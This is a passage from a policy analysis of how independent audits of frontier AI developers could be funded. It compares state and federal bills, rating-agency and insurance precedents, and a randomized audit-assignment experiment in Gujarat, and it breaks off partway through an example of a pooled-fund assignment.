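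Without fees from IVOs, the supervisor loses no income when it removes one from the list, but it has to compete with every other state programme for money. Its workload will also arrive early, because Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order on 18 September that brought several deadlines forward by about a year. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027.

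### Illinois, Connecticut and Congress

Other legislatures have combined duties, seals and licences differently. Kalkar and colleagues compare the American measures, and the table uses their comparison for those outside California.

| Measure | Who must undergo assessment | Why a developer would pay | Who approves the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | Nobody | Possible help in limiting liability | Government Operations Agency |
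| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Legal duty | No named authority |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | Nobody | Support for its case in civil lawsuits | Department of Consumer Protection, which may choose up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Legal duty, if passed | US Department of Commerce |

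Illinois imposes the strongest audit duty of the three states but supervises auditors the least. Its law requires an audit of how a developer assesses catastrophic risks, by auditors who are "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues identify no authority that approves the auditors and no payer other than the developer, so the developer presumably hires and pays its own. "Financially independent" must then mean something narrower than taking no money from the company, such as owning none of its shares, because otherwise no paid auditor would qualify. California's ban on interests that impair objectivity raises the same difficulty, because the audit fee is itself a financial interest.

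Connecticut's pilot is closer to Fathom's model. The state sets the risk standards, and a company whose AI system passes can use the result as evidence in court. The limit of five IVOs makes the pilot easier to supervise, but it also makes each place valuable and gives the department that chooses the IVOs influence over the market. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill would have the state's attorney general license IVOs and let the state revoke a licence if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

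The FRONTIER AI Act would create the most regular demand for audits, with two assessments a year, twice as many as under Illinois's schedule. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs that perform them. A developer could still prefer one licensed IVO to another. The department could also influence which methods and views of AI risk prevail across the country by deciding who holds a licence. An administration that disliked an auditor's conclusions could threaten the auditor's licence without acting against the developer.

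Kalkar and colleagues list no special fund for supervision under the Connecticut or federal measures. Both would rely on ordinary government departments, so taxpayers would pay unless officials could charge fees. Illinois has no approving authority to fund, but it also has nobody whose job is to remove a bad auditor.

Some developers now favour compulsory assessment. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a certain size and for the power to block unsafe releases. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 also describes a framework, published by Anthropic with the essay, that would require each developer to hire a qualified evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test its most capable models and publish a review, including any disagreement with the company's conclusions.

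These publication rights are broader than those in OpenAI's November contracts, but the developer would still hire the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues object to a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress because it would have the government act only on an imminent danger of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An auditor could find serious weaknesses below that threshold without triggering any official response.

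### Credit ratings before 2008

Critics of a paid market for audits often point to credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid an agency to grade each bundle. Many pension funds and other investors could buy only highly rated securities, and US regulators had formally recognised the leading agencies. IVOs might likewise have government recognition and be paid by developers who need their approval.

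As Scholl notes, an agency that refused a bundle the top grade, AAA, lost the fee immediately, while the harm from a generous grade might not appear for a decade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded. This was partly due to a collapse in house prices that few people expected, so the figure alone does not show that payment corrupted the ratings.

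Rating agencies' switch in the 1970s from charging investors to charging bond issuers gives cleaner evidence. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. Standard & Poor's ratings rose after it switched, and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated among bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had most to gain from pleasing the issuer.

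More competition did not fix the problem. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third rating agency, Fitch, gained share in the corporate bond market, the two established agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which borrowers would default. The agencies were competing for the approval of issuers, who did not necessarily want accuracy. This result counts against the theory of regulatory markets, which depends on competition to improve private regulators.

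A developer that shops for ratings can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose three auditors estimate the risk of the same model, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the developer picks one auditor in advance, the expected error is zero. If it sees all three estimates and publishes only the most favourable, the expected error is about 0.85σ in its favour. A developer could do something similar by asking several auditors about their methods and hiring the one whose tests its model is most likely to pass. Requiring developers to disclose every auditor they approached would make this easier to detect.

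The incentives for AI audits are in some respects worse than those for credit ratings. Investors lose money when a rating is wrong, so they have some reason to check it, but many people whom an AI accident could harm never bought the product or saw the audit. Scholl adds that some customers may even prefer an IVO with minimal demands, because they expect the developer to spend the savings on features they want. However, a regulator could closely examine every audit of a frontier developer because only a handful of these developers exist, whereas banks brought rating agencies thousands of securities to grade.

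### What could keep a paid auditor strict

Supporters of licensed audits reply that a lenient auditor also takes a risk. It could lose its licence, its reputation or a lawsuit. A simple inequality shows how large those threats must be. An auditor that cares only about money will stay strict if

p × L / (1 + r)ᵀ > q × F

On the left, p is the chance that somebody eventually exposes a lenient audit, and L is what the auditor then loses. T is the number of years before the exposure, and r is the yearly rate at which the auditor discounts future losses. On the right, q is how much being strict raises the chance of losing a client, and F is the value of that client's future fees.

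If a client is worth $5 million in future fees and strictness has a 50 per cent chance of driving it away, being strict costs the auditor an expected $2.5 million. If a lenient audit has a 10 per cent chance of being exposed after ten years, and the auditor discounts the future at 8 per cent a year, the loss from exposure must exceed about $54 million to outweigh the cost of being strict. If exposure would come after one year, about $27 million would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they show why a distant penalty has to be very large. For comparison, Scholl reports that FTX's accountants paid a fine of $745,000.

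**Licensing** gives auditors more to lose, because an auditor without a licence may lose all its clients. The threat works only if the government is willing to revoke licences. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. AI auditing has the same problem from the start. If there were only three capable auditors, closing one might leave developers unable to meet their legal duty to be audited. Smaller penalties, such as a fine or a one-year ban on new clients, would be more credible.

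**Loss of reputation** can be a stronger threat. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, lost its clients, but only after the enormous bankruptcy of the energy company Enron in 2001 made its audit failures obvious. If an AI model causes no visible accident, or nobody can trace an accident to the model, a poor audit may never come to light. Concern for reputation can also discourage thorough audits if developers tell each other that an auditor is slow or difficult.

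**Liability** would make auditors pay for some of the damage they failed to prevent. This could be a powerful incentive, but small organisations could not cover a billion-dollar loss and might leave the field. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would give licensed IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to a summary by Kalkar and colleagues. This would protect honest auditors from lawsuits by angry developers, but it would also prevent victims from suing careless auditors. A narrower immunity could cover only claims by the audited company.

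All these threats depend on somebody noticing a bad audit. A public supervisor could repeat a sample of tests, compare the results that different auditors report for similar models and investigate after accidents. Bad audits would then be more likely to be caught, and sooner, but this work requires skilled staff and computing power. California and the federal bill would thus spare taxpayers the cost of audits but still rely on a public budget to check the auditors. Financial auditing already combines company-paid auditors with a public supervisor funded by a levy.

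A law can instead reduce the auditor's fear of losing the client by having someone other than the developer assign auditors. The developer then cannot punish a strict auditor by choosing another, and experimental evidence from pollution auditing supports this approach. Scholl acknowledges that lawmakers considered random assignment for credit ratings but argues that it would destroy the competition meant to improve IVOs' methods. Losing that competition matters only if developers would otherwise reward better methods. They might reward tests that are faster or protect secrets better, but the credit-rating evidence gives little reason to expect them to reward tests that find more faults.

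### California's November recommendations

In his September order, Newsom also asked a group of experts, including Hadfield, how California should strengthen its laws. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main proposal is that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing while companies train, develop and release their models. This would make California's optional seal mandatory.

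IVOs would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked independence or skill. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. This last requirement would close a gap in the current private agreements, because a developer could still keep trade secrets from the public but could not use confidentiality to keep a bad result from regulators.

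The report also recommends that the state consider assigning auditors, according to CalMatters. The developer could still pay but would no longer choose the auditor. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the companies would keep working with them. State assignment would ease this pressure if the law also required the developer to admit the assigned auditor and provide the necessary records.

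Another recommendation is a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, rather than to the auditors or their supervisor. California's 2025 law on frontier AI created a consortium to plan CalCompute for research and safety testing. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* lists a plan for the service as due by 1 January 2027. Academics and small evaluators who cannot afford large-scale computing could benefit if the service gives them access.

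The surcharge would probably raise little. If six developers each spent $5 million a year on audits, a rate of 10 per cent would bring in $3 million, far too little to build a computing centre for frontier AI. It would also give developers a small incentive to buy shallower audits or hire cheaper auditors, because the surcharge rises with the price of the audit. A charge based on a developer's revenue or computing power would avoid this problem. The surcharge would do more for safety if legislators also set a minimum scope for audits, so that developers could not reduce the charge by cutting the work.

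The most far-reaching proposal would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, although the developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what had happened. The report also proposes a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their successors.

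An auditor's report would matter far more under this plan, because a bad finding could help justify a shutdown. Developers would have a stronger reason to seek lenient auditors if they could still choose them, which strengthens the case for having the state assign auditors. But assignment would also give the state more power. The same government would write the standards, license the auditors, assign them to companies and order shutdowns based on their findings. A governor who wanted to favour one developer could do so at several of these stages. Court review covers the shutdown, but a quiet decision to send a weak auditor to a friendly company would be much harder to challenge. Published assignment rules, or a random draw among qualified auditors, would leave officials less room for favouritism.

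The proposals are still recommendations and need legislation. Legislators could not propose new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January. The commitment CalMatters quotes covers incident reporting and shutdown authority, not who should hire the auditors. Becerra supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the 2025 law and has since won a seat in Congress, has promised to introduce AI safety legislation there.

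## Compulsory insurance as a way to pay for assessment

A liability insurer must compensate the people its client harms, whereas an auditor hired by a developer does not have to compensate anyone when it misses a danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, therefore proposes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, July 2026) that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would replace the licensed IVOs and would pay for assessments to protect their own capital.

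### From liability to premium

The scheme starts with a liability rule, because an insurer that never pays claims gains nothing from preventing accidents. Weil and Arnold (2025) warned in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance would probably not work without liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current American law, a victim generally has to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Few precautions in frontier AI are well established. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes making developers strictly liable for a defined class of AI disasters, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld objects in an abstract posted on LexBlog that strict liability makes customers pay twice, since many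 victims already have health or other insurance.

The state has to set the minimum cover and decide who may provide it. Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If a captive satisfied the law, Google or Microsoft could insure itself and no outsider would examine its models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) therefore recommends excluding captives and requiring a minimum of about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophic risks. Cristian Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, which would gain from such a law, although other organisations funded the research.

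The next step is underwriting, in which the insurer estimates likely claims and decides whether to offer cover and at what price. Weil expects insurers to consider the computing power used in training, safety test results and how the developer releases its models. The insurer can employ specialists or hire an outside evaluator to inspect the developer, and it can make cover conditional on fixing any problems found. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a new review.

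The yearly premium covers expected claims, the cost of inspection, other expenses and profit. Insurers also charge more when they are unsure of a risk, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine. The developer still pays for the assessment, but the assessor answers to the insurer.

### When an inspection pays for itself

An insurer gains from an inspection if

Δp × min(H, K) > c

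where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, H the harm the accident would cause, K the limit of the cover and c the cost of the inspection. Society gains if Δp × H > c. The two conditions match as long as the harm stays within the cover.

Suppose an inspection costs $5 million a year and the developer carries $2 billion of cover. The figures below are invented.

| | Serious accident | Catastrophe |
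|---|---|---|
| Harm | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance without inspection | 2% | 0.1% |
| Yearly chance with inspection | 1% | 0.05% |
| Expected harm avoided each year | $10 million | $50 million |
| Expected claims the insurer avoids | $10 million | $1 million |

For the serious accident, the insurer spends $5 million on an inspection to save $10 million, and it can share the gain with the developer through a lower premium. For the catastrophe, the public would gain ten times what the same inspection costs, but the insurer would lose $4 million by paying for it.

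The developer's own assets add some incentive. If the developer has $3 billion to lose beyond its cover, the inspection saves it another $1.5 million a year, but the combined benefit is still only half the cost. Trout notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The gap is wider at start-ups, whose value lies mostly in algorithms and staff who can leave.

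More cover helps only up to a point. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover commercially. At that limit, the inspection would save the insurer in the example $10 million, so the insurer would pay for it. But it would refuse to pay for an inspection that cost $15 million, even if the public gained $50 million.

Weil accepts that insurers will price only what he calls the insurable layer of risk, and he wants public oversight of the rest. He argues that the precautions for both overlap, because stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce ordinary claims as well as the chance of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack supports his point about containment. The overlap is weaker for tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since these may do little to reduce ordinary claims.

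### Boilers and reactors

Boiler insurance is an early precedent. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections. Most American states now require boiler inspections and accept those done by an insurer's licensed inspector, so the state doesn't have to employ all the inspectors itself.

In Mannheim, Germany, boiler owners formed an inspection and insurance association in the same year, after an explosion at a local brewery. German states came to accept inspections by such associations in place of official ones, and the associations grew into today's TÜV companies (TÜV is short for "technical inspection association"). One of them, TÜV SÜD, has revenue of more than €3 billion a year. But manufacturers now pay the TÜVs for much of their testing and certification, so that work no longer has the check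 that insurance once provided. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that the certifier had been negligent.

Boilers exploded often enough for inspectors to learn what went wrong, and each explosion did limited damage. Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI because its worst accidents are rare and enormous. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 provides two layers of cover for them. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the owner of each plant site buys $500 million of private liability cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country owes a share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The second layer totals about $15 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme,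 and the owners pay it only after an accident.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, including a possible 5 per cent surcharge. The industry's liability is capped at that amount, and Congress decides whether victims receive more. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year towards their shares, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

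American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, is the only seller of the first layer. Its nuclear engineers inspect plants, and it adjusts premiums according to what they find. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2 per cent of the cover. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island produced the largest payout so far, about $71 million, and no accident has reached the second layer. This record fits the theory that insurers make plants safer, but a strict public regulator also inspects the plants, and the record does not show how much of the effect is due to insurers.

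The liability cap also means that nuclear operators do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service reports that damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics therefore regard the Act as a subsidy, while supporters say that victims get reliable compensation at little cost to taxpayers.

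Weil suggests a similar second layer for AI, in which every frontier developer would help pay for a catastrophe caused by any of them. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would give companies a reason to monitor their rivals and share safety technology, perhaps through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. But six developers would each have to promise $2.5 billion to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. If one went bankrupt, a sixth of the fund would be lost, whereas the nuclear layer would usually remain largely intact if one reactor owner failed.

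### What insurers sold and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Developers could not buy nearly that much AI cover in 2026. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, notes that Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, insured errors by AI models for up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the newspaper that the biggest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but that it did not exist.

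Smaller customers had more choice. Hartford Steam Boiler, now part of Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance to small and medium businesses in March 2026, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. One of its example claims is for water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation guide. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that Google arranged AI cover for its cloud customers with Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re.

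Three other insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, sought permission in 2025 to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes a broader Berkley clause that excludes any claim arising from the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone.

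But many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies, as Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out. The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risk is "silent", meaning that the policy neither mentions nor excludes it. Cyber insurers have begun to cover AI failures explicitly, though often with low limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes a $5 million package that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

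A legal duty to insure would guarantee demand, but insurers would still have to be willing to sell. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, for 6 to 10 per cent of the limit a year. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. At those prices, six developers with $500 million of cover each would pay $180 million to $300 million a year. Insurers would need much of this for claims and reserves, but a tenth of it would provide $18 million to $30 million for inspections, roughly enough for one AAL-3 audit of each developer.

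Trout proposes that if private insurers refuse to provide cover, the government should encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies provide cover jointly if no mutual is formed. Without a fallback like this, a compulsory insurance law could stop frontier development because nobody would sell the policy.

### Pricing without a history of losses

Frontier AI has caused too few large losses for insurers to calculate its risks from past claims. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of accidents. They can begin with a cautious price and adjust it as they learn.

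Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, write for the Institute for Law & AI that cyber insurers largely failed to lower their customers' exposure to attack. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* adds that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed the means to verify customers' safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff argue in Lawfare that insurers are unlikely to price AI risk in ways that make developers reduce it.

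Cyber insurers nevertheless made money. Trout reports that they paid out only 32.4 per cent of their premiums in claims in 2017, the year of the very costly WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Insurers can evidently price a whole market well enough to profit without knowing which customers are careful. They may do the same in AI by basing premiums on a developer's size, and compulsory insurance would then fund very little assessment.

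Frontier AI gives insurers more reason to inspect, because they would have a few clients with very large policies instead of thousands with small ones. But an insurer that pays for an expensive inspection this year may lose the client next year to a rival that spent nothing. A law could remove the temptation to skip inspections by requiring every insurer to commission an assessment of a set depth before offering cover.

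### Losses that arrive together

Insurance works best when one customer's accident says little about the next customer's. If each of n policies has losses with standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

An insurer with 10,000 similar policies can predict its total claims closely if losses are independent, because the standard deviation of the average loss per policy is only 1% of that for a single policy. A correlation of just 0.1 between losses raises this to about 32%, and selling more policies barely reduces it. Thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model, so a single fault could cause correlated losses. An Aon executive, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, said that the industry could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error.

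AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising some extra capital from investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors would deposit money as collateral, receive regular payments from the developer and lose the deposit if a defined disaster occurred. For losses too large for the private market to cover, Trout (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer and charge developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. That fee would be more like a levy than an insurance premium, since the state would collect it.

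### Secret findings and powerful insurers

An insurer needs an inspection report to set its price, but it gains little from publishing it. Rivals could copy the work, and victims could use it in court. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid liability by hiding information instead of reducing harm. If insurers keep AI findings private, developers pay for testing but the public learns only that an insurer agreed to cover them. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

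American motor insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes safety ratings of cars. AI insurers could fund a shared evaluator in the same way, so developers would neither choose the evaluator nor pay it directly. However, insurers can buy cars to crash-test, while an AI evaluator would depend on clauses in the insurance contract that require the developer to give it access.

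If the law forbids development without insurance, an insurer can stop a developer by refusing cover. In the nuclear industry, the plant operators' mutual insurer requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants. According to Trout, when a power company did not act on the Institute's warnings, the Institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. An AI body with similar influence could force a reckless developer to change course, but it could also punish a developer that its other members disliked.

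Trout favours a single specialised insurer because it would keep the benefits of its own safety research and could not lose clients to a cheaper rival. But a developer it rejected would have no other insurer to turn to. A mutual run by the leading developers would be even more problematic, since they would set the premiums of new competitors. Regulators could require published pricing rules and an independent appeal against refusals, though the appeal judges would need the technical knowledge that the insurance model was supposed to spare the government from needing.

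Under compulsory insurance, developers pay premiums directly to insurers, so a legislature cannot cut an assessor's budget or spend the money elsewhere. But the state still compels the payment and decides how much cover developers need and which insurers may provide it. It can also put pressure on insurers, as the G7 countries did against Russia from December 2022, when they barred their companies from insuring tankers that carried Russian crude oil sold above $60 a barrel.

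## Auditors assigned and paid from a common pool

Developers can pay for audits without hiring the auditors if they all pay into one fund and its administrator decides who audits whom. An insurer also stands between a developer and its assessor, but it has no reason to pay for an inspection that costs more than the claims it prevents. A fund can buy as much auditing as its income allows. The best evidence that this arrangement makes auditors more honest comes from factories in western India.

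### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in the state of Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded the later research. In response, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Smaller plants in this group hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

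The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But auditors and plants told researchers that a report sold for as little as $200 to $300, although the sampling and laboratory work for a typical textile factory cost about $800. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The Board distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

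Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a replacement together with the Board. Their sample was all 473 plants eligible for private audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

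1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. This covered the cost of an average audit plus a small margin. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods.
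4. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the repeats.

To set the second-year fees, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the repeat reading for each pollutant, measured in standard deviations. They averaged the gaps for water and for air and combined them as

Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

An auditor whose readings all matched the repeats scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000. Readings that were too high could cancel out ones that were too low, so the score was better at detecting consistent bias than random error.

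### What the auditors and the plants did

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke. In the repeat readings, 59 per cent were over it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with only 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

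The new rules reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reports remained, since 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it was assigned than at one that hired it. Auditing therefore became stricter without better auditors, which is encouraging for a field as small as AI evaluation.

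Plants under the new rules also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. Nearly all the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the reductions, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This matches how the Board punished violations. It rarely took severe action over small breaches, but it threatened closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit.

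The emissions result is less secure than the honesty result. Capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated effect to about 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to believe those readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules received the first three parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor that nobody checks can take a higher fee and still make up the readings. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some checking. Random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

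The accuracy payments began only in the second year. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the payments had an effect of their own, but something else could have changed at the same time. Weaker evidence suggests that repeat visits mattered too. After the colleges had checked an auditor's work at a plant under the old rules, that auditor's reports on other such plants became more accurate.

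The experiment also did not test whether a regulator can collect money for a common pool from reluctant companies, because the researchers raised the money for the auditors' fees themselves.

A reform in Italy gives better evidence on random selection alone. Italian municipalities used to choose their own auditors, but under a 2011 law a computer draws the names from a regional list in a public session. Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that the share of auditors reappointed to the same municipality fell from 57 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Reported budget surpluses also fell, which they interpret as a sign of more honest accounts. The digits in the accounts moved closer to the pattern expected of unmanipulated figures in central and southern Italy, but not across the country as a whole.

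Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022) studied the same reform and found that surpluses rose, mainly because municipalities collected more tax. Honest accounts might look worse at first and then lead a council to improve its finances, but neither study shows that this happened. Both studies conclude that the draw broke the ties between auditors and local politicians, and both find larger effects where those ties were more likely to have been a problem.

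Gujarat adopted only part of the package. The Board approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012, but it needed the court's consent and did not begin the new system until 2015. As of 2019, according to 3ie, it had still not introduced repeat checks on site, and officials reviewed the reports themselves. The experiment therefore never tested the version Gujarat uses, which lacks the checks that made cheating risky. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but changed nothing, partly because they had no existing system of outside auditors to reform.

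### Two proposals for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary pool called the AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would provide the initial money, perhaps by expanding its AI Safety Fund. The Assessment Fund, rather than the companies, would select and pay the assessors.

For example, each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, and the amount would rise as companies invested more. However, a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company has little capital spending, so it could pay very little while building some of the most capable models.

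An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, approve testing methods and rotate assessors after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The plan cites the Meridian Institute's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but that arrangement ended the same year. No law backs the plan, so a company that disliked its assigned assessor could refuse access or stop contributing.

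Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory and divide two powers that a single regulator might otherwise hold. A designation body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and reviews the quality of their work. A fund administrator collects the companies' fees, assigns IVOs and pays them. The administrator sits within the designation body but has its own governance, which excludes both companies and IVOs. A publicly accountable body approves the administrator's budget and fees, and an independent auditor examines its accounts every year.

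The administrator divides the money among five accounts. The right-hand column compares them with the Gujarat experiment.

| Account | What it pays for | Counterpart in Gujarat |
|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The IVOs' regular work | The auditors' fees |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, responses to incidents and reviews of disputed findings | The colleges' repeat visits |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests and better access to information | None; measurement methods already existed |
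| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many evaluations | None; reports went to the plant and the Board |
| Administration and oversight | Assignments, security, appeals and financial audits | Work done by the research team |

If Gujarat is a guide, the reserve is the most important of the five parts and the easiest to cut, since it is the part the state dropped. Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, documented risks or evidence trigger its release, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto a repeat test. A legislature would still have to set a minimum share for the reserve to stop the administrator from spending the money on regular audits.

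### One assignment from fee to publication

Suppose a large developer plans to release a model in September. This example and its amounts are invented, but the steps follow Kalkar and colleagues' design.

1. In January the developer pays a fee of $6 million for the year, based on how many families of models it has, how often they change and how complex they are to assess. It owes this amount whoever the auditor turns out to be, and the administrator can enforce payment.
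2. The administrator invites proposals to test whether the model could help someone carry out cyberattacks. Companies and IVOs can comment on technical details but have no vote on the award.
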